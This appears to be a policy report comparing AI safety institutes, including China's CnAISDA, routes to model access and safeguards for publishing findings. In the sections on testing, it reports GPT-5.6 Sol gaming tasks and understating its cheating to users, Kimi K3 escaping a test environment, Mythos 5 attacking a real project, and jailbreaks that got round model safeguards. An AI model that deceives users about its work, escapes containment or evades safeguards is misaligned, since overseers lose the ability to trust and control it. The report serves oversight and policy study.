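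The association's best-known figures are Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. All three were prominent before the association existed, and their influence comes more from their careers than from any office in it.

### How Chinese law registers and supervises associations

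Chinese law calls a non-profit membership association a "social group". Under the 2016 version of the State Council's *Regulations on the Registration and Administration of Social Groups*, founding one normally requires two approvals. First, a supervising authority, usually a government department in the same field, must agree. The founders of a national group then apply to the Ministry of Civil Affairs for registration, which makes the group a legal person.

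The supervising authority continues afterwards to review changes to the group's charter, oversee its activities, receive reports on its donations and make the first check of its annual report. *2025年社会组织管理重要政策解读*, a briefing on the rules by 宋, also lists reviews of Communist Party work and of foreign-related activities. The power to review foreign-related activities would matter a great deal for an association whose main business is talking to foreigners.

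Under rules in force since January 2026, the Ministry of Civil Affairs annually inspects a group's activities, changes of personnel and sources of money. If a group breaks the regulations, the ministry can suspend its activities, order it to replace the managers responsible or cancel its registration.

The State Council revised the regulations on 17 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise regulations on registration administration* (2026). Lexis China's *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026) reports that the main changes concern mergers, debts and the closing of industry associations. The conditions for founding a group therefore probably did not change, and CnAISDA does not obviously meet them.

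| Condition for a national social group | What is public about CnAISDA |
|---|---|
| At least 30 member organizations, or 50 members if some are individuals | Eight founding organizations |
| Full-time staff | None apparent in 2025 |
| At least 100,000 yuan in funds | No separate budget apparent in 2025 |
| Fixed premises | An address at Tsinghua |
| Consent of a supervising authority | No authority named |
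| Special approval to use "China" in the name | No approval published |

No public record shows that the association has registered or has a supervising authority. It is probably an informal network without legal personality, but this is not certain. Tsinghua's first list of members ended in "etc.", so there may be more than eight. The association may also have hired staff since 2025, and the State Council can exempt a group from registration.

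The name may be another sign that the association is not a registered group. In Chinese it means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", with "development" before "safety" and no word for "association". The English version is a loose translation at best, although the Ministry of Civil Affairs' 2024 naming rules tell registered groups to follow the principles of translation when they use a foreign name. The founders could settle the question by citing an entry on the ministry's public platform for looking up the names of registered groups.

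Beijing-AISI, by contrast, states that the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it. The institute's foreign partners therefore know which office to ask about its authority, unlike those of CnAISDA.

If the association is unregistered, a member such as Tsinghua would have to sign its contracts. The regulations also forbid unregistered bodies from operating as social groups. Officials have little reason to enforce this rule against a network the government supports, but if that support ended, the association would have no legal status to rely on.

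### Supervision, members' ties and endorsement

The state could influence the association in three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

Formal supervision would give one authority control over the association itself, including its charter, foreign funding and continued existence. This would be the most direct form of control, but nobody has shown that CnAISDA is formally supervised.

The members' own ties to the state are much better documented. MIIT oversees CAICT and CCID, and the government backs BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory. University presidents are generally Party officials, according to Singer and colleagues, so research priorities tend to follow national goals. These ties let the state influence who leads each member, what it studies and probably what it publishes. A ministry that disliked one of CAICT's test results could put pressure on CAICT directly, whatever the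 association's legal form.

Official endorsement gives the state control over who speaks for China abroad. Tsinghua's account of the launch, the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), says that the members founded the association "under the support of the Chinese government". An official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the powerful economic planning agency, later publicly confirmed the founders' claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which has the same authors as the Carnegie study.

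The NDRC is therefore the most likely sponsor, though endorsing a body is different from supervising it. The government has been more explicit about its role in other cases. CSET's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* names the NDRC and three other central agencies as leaders of the group that set up that alliance in 2017. With CnAISDA, the government can take credit for a successful dialogue and attribute an awkward statement to individual professors. It could also endorse a different body without repealing anything.

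### What the association does, and what its members do

Most of the association's own work is meetings and joint statements. At the Paris launch, it called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks to people. It wanted the United Nations to be the central forum for governance, with safety institutes sharing their methods and discussing common risks.

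The association reissued a set of safety commitments by Chinese companies at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The industry alliance had published the original in December 2024 with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek did not sign the new version, which put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. The association has no evident way to make a company sign or to check whether it keeps the commitments.

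A year later the association held a closed-door workshop at the same conference. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including members of conference delegations from the UK, the US, Singapore, South Korea and India. The subjects were technical and included automated testing of frontier models and a scale for rating the maturity of a company's safety practices. But Yao presented the testing as the work of a Tsinghua team, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented the scale.

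The members also hold their own events. On the day of the workshop, Tsinghua's governance institute ran a public forum at the conference for more than 300 people, which it described in *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). It organized the forum with other partners, so even the association's hub does some of its international work outside the association.

The association's members, including CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory, do the model testing. Their tests range from checking for content that the government considers harmful to China's image to checking for advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues warn that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

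The Shanghai laboratory's work is the closest to that of a foreign institute. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework for managing frontier risks and used it to assess Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory ran tests with the UK institute's Inspect software and covered risks that Chinese evaluators had seldom studied, such as strategic deception. The results are public, but they are the laboratory's findings and not an official Chinese assessment.

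The association said in July 2026 that it would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation". It does not appear to have published a model evaluation under its own name.

### Whether a loose network can speak for China

The strongest argument for the loose form is diplomatic. Professors can discuss the loss of control over AI without committing their government to anything, and can keep meeting when relations between governments are bad. Singer and colleagues call the association a possible "docking point" for international coordination. Without it, foreign institutes could deal with the members one by one, as Singapore did with BAAI on red-teaming, but would have to work out for themselves whom Beijing wanted them to meet.

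A loose network still faces political obstacles. In March 2025 the US put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The listing makes technical cooperation riskier for an American partner, though it does not forbid ordinary conversation. Every joint project with an association that includes BAAI carries the same risk.

The opposing view is that foreign governments need a counterpart who can make decisions. Suppose the UK institute found that a new Chinese model could help people attack power stations. It could warn Yao or Xue, who would probably know which officials to call. But CnAISDA could not order the developer to fix the model, nor could it promise that Beijing would keep the warning secret. A ministry might be able to do both.

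*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the association "an authoritative formal channel" but describes its relationship with the government as ambiguous. The association is a good channel to Chinese experts, and the government's endorsement shows that Beijing wants those conversations. But it has much less authority to negotiate for the state. China did not rely on it for that even in Paris, where a vice premier led the official delegation, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

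A stronger legal form might not solve the problem either. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) found that many actors contest AI policy in China despite the national government's influence. An institute with its own statute would still have to compete with several ministries, and foreign governments would still need to know which body had the final say.

In July 2026 the Chinese state launched an intergovernmental body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai with 29 founding countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia (Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026)). President Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the launch conference. Governments can join the organization, whereas CnAISDA brings together researchers. China still did not belong to the international network of safety institutes that month, so CnAISDA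 had not gained it formal membership.

Domestic supervision is also still unfinished. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to quickly establish a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Party had set a similar goal two years earlier. If the government builds that system, it could give CnAISDA a role, but a ministry or CAICT would be an easier choice because both already have staff.

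### The six questions applied to CnAISDA

1. Who appoints and dismisses the director? The association has not announced a director. Tsinghua's account of the July 2026 workshop gives the speakers' titles at their own institutions and none in the association.

2. Who sets the budget, and for how long? It had no visible budget of its own in 2025. The members presumably pay for its events, which leaves it dependent on their goodwill but also gives the government no separate grant to cut.

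3. Who decides what it tests? Each member chooses its own tests, subject to the priorities of whoever funds and oversees it.

4. Who approves publication? The members probably agree on joint statements among themselves, though they have published no procedure. Each decides on its own research, again under state oversight, and no known rule gives the association a right to publish a finding that a ministry wants to withhold.

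5. Who can abolish or move it? The founders could stop working together, and the government could end the association's diplomatic role by withdrawing its endorsement. The laboratories would survive and could go on testing models.

6. What entitles it to see a model? Nothing beyond the developer's consent, as far as the public record shows. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out safety assessments, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output, but they do not give the association access. Its members can test open-weight models without asking anyone, as foreign institutes can.

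## How legal form affects access to models

Any institute can obtain an open-weight model after its release, but an institute usually needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model closely, or to examine any model before its release. The developer may promise access or sign an agreement to provide it. A law may require the developer to cooperate, or another part of government may pressure it to do so.

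| Route | What the institute can see | For how long | Who approves publication | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | The product that customers get, or the whole model if its weights are open | Indefinitely for a downloaded model | The institute or its government | It can close an account but cannot take back open weights |
| A company's promise | Whatever the company offers | Until the company changes its mind | Whoever the two sides agree on | Bad publicity |
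| Written voluntary agreement | Often unreleased models, sometimes with weaker safeguards | As the agreement provides | The institute or its government, within the agreement's secrecy terms | The institute loses access, usually with no legal remedy |
| Legal power | Whatever the law lists, such as source code | As long as the law allows | The authority, within secrecy laws | Fines |
| Pressure from another arm of government | Whatever that arm obtains and shares | Until the pressure ends | The officials applying the pressure | Export controls or a delayed release |

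Legal power is the only route to model access that depends directly on an institute's legal basis. The EU's AI Office can compel access to a model on the European market, and no other institute is known to have a comparable power. The others have to ask, so comparing them helps show whether legal form matters when a company can refuse.

### Testing models that are already public

The US center's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek shows how much a tester can do without an agreement. DeepSeek had no say in the tests or the report. The center downloaded three of the Chinese developer's models and compared them with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When it also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

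The US and UK bodies could test Kimi K3 together in July 2026 for the same reason. In the August letter published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Ro Khanna quotes the two bodies' finding that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. He also cites private researchers who reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. Outsiders can check and add to a government's findings when a model's weights are public.

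Testing an open-weight model after its release may come too late, because the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. A tester who uses an ordinary account to test a closed model faces the same safeguards as any customer, usually cannot see the model's full reasoning, and may lose the account for attempting an attack.

Companies now also release the same model in different versions. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available but limits direct access to Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, to people and organizations it has vetted. An institute without that approval can test how well Fable's safeguards work, but it cannot directly measure what the model could do without them.

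### Promises and written agreements

A promise is the weakest way for an institute to get early access to models. The companies at Bletchley Park committed to independent testing in November 2023, but the UK institute could do little except ask again if they didn't follow through. Politico reported the following April that most of the leading developers had yet to give the institute their newest models before release.

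The US center sought firmer access to models in August 2024, when it signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the center would receive major new models before and after their release. The center and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the center would work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* notes that the agreements went further than the safety commitments 16 companies had made to the Biden administration, because they let the government review the models.

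*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the memoranda were still not legally binding. If OpenAI had withheld a model, the center could have complained but not sued. The Congressional Research Service adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The center published results on both companies' models that year, but readers had no assurance that it would do so again.

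On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public account of what such agreements allow. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. This matters because evaluators learn little about whether a model could help build a weapon if it refuses to try. Experts from other agencies could join the tests, and the agreements allowed for classified work.

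The announcement did not specify how long access would last, who could publish the results or what would happen if a company withdrew. Within a week the announcement had disappeared. On 11 May the link led to an error message and later to the center's website (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

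There is no sign that removing the page ended the agreements, and Transformer's sources said in July that the center was still testing frontier models. But the removal shows a weakness of access by agreement. The public knows about the American agreements only what the department or the companies choose to disclose, whereas the EU's AI Act publicly sets out what the AI Office may demand.

### What the companies' own reports show

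The UK and US bodies make a useful comparison because both are part of the executive and neither can compel a company to hand over a model. Transformer claims that recent system cards, the reports companies publish on new models and their tests, list weaknesses found by the UK institute but none found by the US center.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) supports the British half of the claim. OpenAI let the UK institute see the exact wording of its safety policies, the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and live results from the classifiers that flag dangerous content. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks (methods that work on many different requests) in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find more.

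The institute could also read the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In one experiment, testers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, machine learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. In its chain of thought, the model often described its strategy as cheating, but it played this down or left it out when it reported to the user. A tester who saw only the final message could have missed the deception.

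The institute had the full reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the older models it used as a comparison, so OpenAI advises caution about some of the differences between Sol and those models.

The part of the claim about the US center also holds for the chapter on safeguards, where a reader would expect to find vulnerabilities. The chapter describes work by the UK institute and four private testing organizations but none by the US center. However, the contents list of the system card for OpenAI's previous model, *GPT-5.5*, has separate sections for cyber evaluations by the US center and the UK institute, so OpenAI was willing to include the center's work then. The June halt to the center's publications may explain the change, or the center may have found nothing that the UK institute had missed.

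Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 includes the UK institute's tests on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The US center's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards became public through a company announcement, so the center may have tested a model even if the system card lists no tests by it.

In a system card, the company also gives its own account of outside evaluators' findings. METR, an American nonprofit evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on its software tasks that METR did not trust the resulting measure of the model's ability. OpenAI reported this but added that the behaviour might reflect better instruction-following and greater persistence. METR published its own full report, so readers can compare the two. The UK institute has also published its own results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports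 that these include a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. When an institute cannot publish its findings, readers have only the company's account.

### The American framework for early access

President Trump's June 2026 order was meant to make early access more regular by giving the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer's other partners get it. Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask whether the framework covers an unfinished model and can help the government choose the partners. The government has to accept limits on how it uses the model and what it discloses.

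The 30-day access period was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, recounts that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The testing of GPT-5.6 suggests what testers can do in about a month. The four private organizations began testing its safeguards on 3 June, five weeks before OpenAI published the system card, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. But the UK institute was still finding jailbreaks in its latest round, so 30 days may be enough to find serious problems but not most of them.

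The framework applies only to models above the NSA's threshold of cyber ability, but the agency wants to see every model. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. One argument for seeing every model is that the NSA may not know whether a model exceeds the threshold until it has tested it. But the framework is voluntary and gives the NSA no right to test models, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to participate.

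Outsiders still cannot check the terms. The administration declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration had reached an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that large developers have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Companies that know the threshold can plan their releases around it, which gives them an advantage over smaller competitors that have to guess.

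Legal writers disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the administration would need an existing statutory power or a new act of Congress to lawfully require approval before release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Both can be right, because officials can disadvantage companies that refuse even without a legal power that applies to the framework itself.

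The events of June 2026 support the second view. After the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, reports that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Five senators later asked officials what legal authority they had relied on in telling a developer to change a model and raising the prospect of export controls. The senators also asked how a company could appeal (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

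*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He names neither the models nor his sources, so this is weaker evidence than the public record on Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right, the part of the US government with the most access to models is an intelligence agency that publishes little about what it finds.

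The US center may benefit from this pressure, because a worried company has more reason to cooperate with every government tester. But officials outside the center decide when to apply it, what they want in return and whether the center sees the results.

### How a security clearance changes access

A tester who wants to know whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon needs a security clearance to compare its answers with real designs. Without one, she can compare them only with published science, and she might not recognize a correct answer that governments keep secret. But if she tests against real designs, her questions and the correct answers are secret, and the score may be too.

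Developers may also share more with cleared testers, because those testers face criminal penalties for leaking some of what they learn. The center's 2026 agreements allow classified testing, and the June order calls for a classified way of measuring cyber abilities. Both probably improve the tests but reduce what the center can publish about them.

The recent work on encryption is an example. VandeHei reports that, starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the US center that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. The public learned of the problem in December, when the NSA issued a warning and OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption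 that protects the internet.

The center therefore had access to important information for months that it couldn't publish. The secrecy was reasonable, because an early report could have shown attackers where to look. But the public usually can't tell whether a secret is justified or just convenient. An institute can reduce this problem by also running a set of unclassified tests on every model, so it has something to publish even when its most sensitive findings stay secret.

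Legal form affects how easily an institute can work with secret material. Civil servants can apply for security clearance as part of their jobs. A university institute with foreign students, or a consortium that includes companies, would find such work harder but not impossible, since governments also clear private contractors.

### Private evaluators with access like employees

State status does not appear to be essential for access. In autumn 2026 METR, a private evaluator, obtained unusually deep access to Anthropic, and soon afterwards OpenAI made similar arrangements with four evaluators.

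In September, Anthropic promised METR "wide-ranging access", according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company announced that six METR staff had employee-like access and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

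OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Tester | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access like employees | Narrow redactions, no veto |
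| Four assessors at OpenAI | Work inside the company within an agreed scope | Redactions and requests for delay |
| UK institute, GPT-5.6 | Full reasoning and details of the safeguards | No public terms |
| US center, 2026 agreements | Unreleased models, often with weaker safeguards | No public terms; officials halted reviews of American models in June |

On paper, METR is freer to publish what it finds at Anthropic than the US center has been since June. It is also better placed to study how a company makes decisions. A government tester who receives a finished model can measure what the model does, but someone who works inside the company may see whether managers acted on an internal warning.

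These evaluators' access is less secure than a bank examiner's, however. A bank cannot refuse an examiner with a legal right to enter, or replace her with someone it prefers, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could decline to renew the arrangements. METR has a good reputation and could embarrass a company that ended its access after a critical report, but it could not force the company to restore it.

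Private evaluators also lack most of the secret information that governments have, and they cannot count on a prime minister to act on their warnings. State status therefore gives an evaluator some advantages, but developers evidently don't require it before granting access to their models.

### Joint tests in the international network

Members of the international network of institutes test models together, but they have mostly done so without sharing confidential access. In their first joint exercise, presented in San Francisco in November 2024, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. The US, UK and Singapore led the work and found that small differences in how testers set up the same test could change the results.

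Later exercises worked similarly. A few members wrote a shared set of tasks and scoring rules, and others adapted the tasks to their own languages, ran them and compared the results. In a second exercise, whose results came out in February 2025, members tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages. The models could be downloaded, so no member had to ask a developer to give the others access. A third exercise extended the testing to AI agents.

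This cooperation especially helps small institutes. Kenya's institute can contribute tests in Swahili and learn from the British and Singaporean methods without building a full laboratory. But the cooperation does not help an institute see a closed model before release, because no public rule of the network obliges members to share models, and a developer's secrecy terms would usually prevent them from doing so.

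Two members of the network can test a model together if the developer agrees. The UK and US bodies had a separate memorandum with each other when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release in 2024. Both had access to the models, so they could divide the tasks and compare results. When their access later diverged, neither the memorandum nor membership of the network is known to have made it equal again.

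### The effects of money, skill and nationality

Access differed most clearly over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had given access to similar American organizations but not to the UK institute. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had done a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

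Anthropic gave no reason. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, and the White House's request to withhold new models is an obvious possible explanation. But OpenAI cooperated, so access had not stopped everywhere. Anthropic may also have been cautious because Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests in July, although there is no public evidence that this was a reason.

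Legal form explains little of the episode. The institute had moved to the Cabinet Office in July, but it was still a government unit that relied on developers' consent, as it had been when Anthropic gave it earlier models. Its budget and skills had not collapsed over the summer either. The companies' home country probably mattered more. The US government can threaten an American developer with export controls or offer it government contracts, while the British government has much less leverage.

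Nationality can also limit an institute's access when governments do not intend to exclude it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that American limits on foreign access also affect safety institutes in allied countries. It argues that this weakens the evidence and trust governments would need in a shared crisis. A British institute with its own act of Parliament would have faced the same American restrictions.

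Being close to the developers does not guarantee better public results, though. The US center is in the same country as the developers and, according to Transformer, has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But the UK institute has far more money and more than three times as many staff, which helps explain why it finds so much. The June halt also helps explain why the US center publishes so little about American models.

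Skill is harder to separate from money, because a larger budget pays for more experts and computers. METR provides some evidence that skill matters by itself. It is a private nonprofit with no authority over companies, but it has deeper access at Anthropic than any government institute is known to have. Companies presumably value what it can find, and its approval may also help their reputations. Being American may have helped METR too, although Apollo Research began in London and became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

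Legal power should matter most when a company refuses access, but there has been no clear test of this in the EU yet. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the older Mythos 5 in September. The AI Office has yet to announce an evaluation, and no developer is publicly known to have refused it access. Until a developer does refuse, nobody can say how much faster or more complete compelled access would be than the access the UK institute gets by asking.

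## What protects an institute's findings from political and industry pressure

Access to a model does the public little good if a minister or a company can suppress the results. The table compares the main institutes on the points most relevant to that risk. "Not established" means that public information doesn't settle the point.

| Institute | Legal form | Supervising authority | Statutory basis | Who appoints the director | Who controls publication | Power to compel access |
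|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Directorate of a department | Cabinet Office | None | Ministers and senior officials | Usually the institute, under ministers | No |
| US | Unit of a standards agency | NIST and Commerce; informally the White House | None of its own | Commerce Department | White House officials, for reviews of American models | No |
| EU | Part of the European Commission | Commission | AI Act | Commission | Commission | Yes, for models on the EU market |
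| Australia | Unit of a department | Industry department | None known | Not established | Not established | None known |
| Japan | Unit of a public agency | IPA and a council of ministries | None | Government and IPA | Not established | No |
| South Korea | Unit of a state-funded laboratory | ETRI and the science ministry | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Probably ETRI | Not established | No |
| Singapore | University center | NTU and IMDA | None known | Probably NTU | Not established | No |
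| Canada | Ministry, public corporation and charity | Innovation ministry | None known | Government | Probably the ministry; researchers for grant-funded work | No |
| France | Network of four public bodies | SGDSN and DGE | None known | Not established | Not established | No |
| India | Hub with partner cells | IT ministry, through IndiaAI | None known | Not established | Not established | None known |
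| China | Association, probably unregistered | Not established | None known | No director announced | Members, for their own research | None known |

No institute in the table appears to have a director legally protected from dismissal or a legal duty to publish its model evaluations. An institute described as "independent" may still be open to political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls the US center "an independent division of the Commerce Department" but also reports that its officials answer informally to the White House.

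### A statute and a separate legal personality

A statute stops a minister from closing an institute or rewriting its duties by announcement, which is how a British minister changed the UK institute's remit in 2025. A government with a majority in parliament can still amend the act, but it has to do so in public. The act also protects only what it mentions. South Korea's Article 12, for example, lists the institute's tasks but does not protect its reports. To protect findings, an act has to specify who decides what to test and when to publish.

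Separate legal personality lets an institute sign its own agreements with developers, which helps most when the government has other business with the same company. In Canada's memorandum with Cohere, for example, officials could in principle have made concessions on testing to get better terms elsewhere. An institute that negotiated for itself would have less reason to make that trade.

But whoever appoints an institute's leaders and funds it can still influence it, as the economy minister can with Japan's IPA. A developer could also sue an institute with legal personality directly for breach of confidence, a risk that a government unit largely avoids. A small institute might withdraw a report that a ministry's lawyers would have defended.

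### Protection from dismissal

A director can publish an unwelcome finding without losing the job if the post has a fixed term and a minister can dismiss the director only for misconduct or incapacity. A rule like this would have given Collin Burns, who was removed from the US center after four days, grounds to challenge the decision.

American law now makes such a rule harder to write. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that President Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains that Congress had allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office", and the administration had alleged none of these. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies.

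After this ruling, Congress probably could not create an AI testing agency whose heads the president was unable to remove. But the director of the US center is a more junior official, appointed by a department. The Supreme Court has let Congress protect some junior officials with limited duties from removal, and a director who tests models but has no power over companies might qualify. That would be a reason to keep regulatory powers out of the center, but no director could rely on such protection until a court rules on the question.

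British law has no such obstacle, because Parliament can limit a minister's power to dismiss the holder of any post. In either country, a government could still leave the director's post vacant, make the job difficult enough that the director resigns, or refuse a second term. Appointing directors for a single long term removes the threat of refusing a second.

### Funding for several years, and the gap between Britain and the US

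A multi-year budget stops a government from punishing an institute at the next annual budget vote. It gives less protection if the government has only promised the money, as with the UK institute's funding until 2030.

The UK institute has a much larger budget than the US center. Transformer estimates that it is six times as large, while ABC News carried an estimate of eight times. The estimates differ mainly because only Transformer counts the US center's loan. With US totals of about $15 million and $10 million respectively, they imply similar UK budgets of just under $90 million and about $80 million a year.

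In a third comparison, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the UK institute's total government funding at £360 million, or about $480 million, and the US center's funding for the year at $10 million. Because the British figure is a total, the 48-to-1 ratio does not compare annual budgets. Spread evenly over six years, the British funding would come to about $80 million a year. The article does not state the period, so this is only a rough check on the other estimates. The £120 million that the Treasury announced in October would widen the gap.

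The gap in staff is smaller. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at the UK institute in May, and Transformer reports that it has more than three times as many staff as the US center, which implies about 30 at the center. On these figures, the UK institute has perhaps $850,000 per employee and the US center about $500,000. The UK institute awards some of its money to outside researchers as grants, so the difference in money available per tester is probably smaller.

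An institute's budget can affect its findings even when nobody interferes with them. In July the UK institute warned that low-budget tests may understate how dangerous a model is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a network in an hour might succeed if the testers pay for a week of computing. A poorly funded institute could therefore honestly report that a model lacks an ability it has. A government that wanted reassuring results could get them by cutting the institute's computing budget, without censoring its reports.

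Even a guaranteed budget may buy less testing each year. Narayan told Parliament in September that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Longer tasks generally cost more to run, so a fixed sum would cover fewer of them.

### A duty to publish

If an institute had a duty to publish, officials would need a legal exception to withhold a report. The US center had no such duty in June 2026, so White House officials could tell it to stop.

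Car safety ratings offer a model for AI institutes. According to ABC News, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the damage to the dummies inside and shares the data with the public. The agency is part of an ordinary government department, yet buyers expect a rating for each popular new car and would notice if the ratings stopped. AI institutes have no comparable routine, so a missing report attracts less attention.

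Even under a duty to publish, officials can choose harmless subjects, delay a report until it no longer matters or move sensitive findings into spoken briefings. The duty also needs exceptions. A New York Times reporter watched four of the UK institute's experts use thousands of automated prompts to make a chatbot give instructions for producing anthrax, and the newspaper agreed not to name the system. The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of that secrecy is clearly right, but outsiders cannot judge the rest. An institute could help by publishing each year how many reports it withheld and why.

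### Outside review

Outside reviewers can catch weak methods and self-serving accounts of an institute's own mistakes. They can also protect the institute, because a minister who dismisses a finding as poor science has to contend with the reviewers' opinion. The UK institute had no independent investigator after one of its tests went wrong in July 2026. In October the British government promised to look at how to identify and report near misses involving AI (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Reporting would help here only if someone outside the institute examined the reports about its tests.

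Review usually comes after the event, so it cannot stop a minister from suppressing a finding. Its value also depends on who chooses the reviewers and whether they can see secret results.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility

The law gives the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) most of these safeguards. The OBR makes the British government's official economic and budget forecasts, which the Treasury made until 2010. Like the UK institute, it gives ministers technical findings they may not welcome and has no power to make them act.

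Parliament established the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011. The chancellor, the finance minister, appoints its chair and two other members to run the forecasts, but only with the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. They can serve up to two five-year terms. The chancellor can dismiss them on grounds such as bankruptcy, misconduct or being "unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job. A chancellor could interpret that last phrase broadly, so the more important protection is that the committee must also consent to a dismissal.

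In September 2026, seven of the committee's eleven members belonged to the governing Labour Party, so the committee could block a dismissal only if some of them defied their own government.

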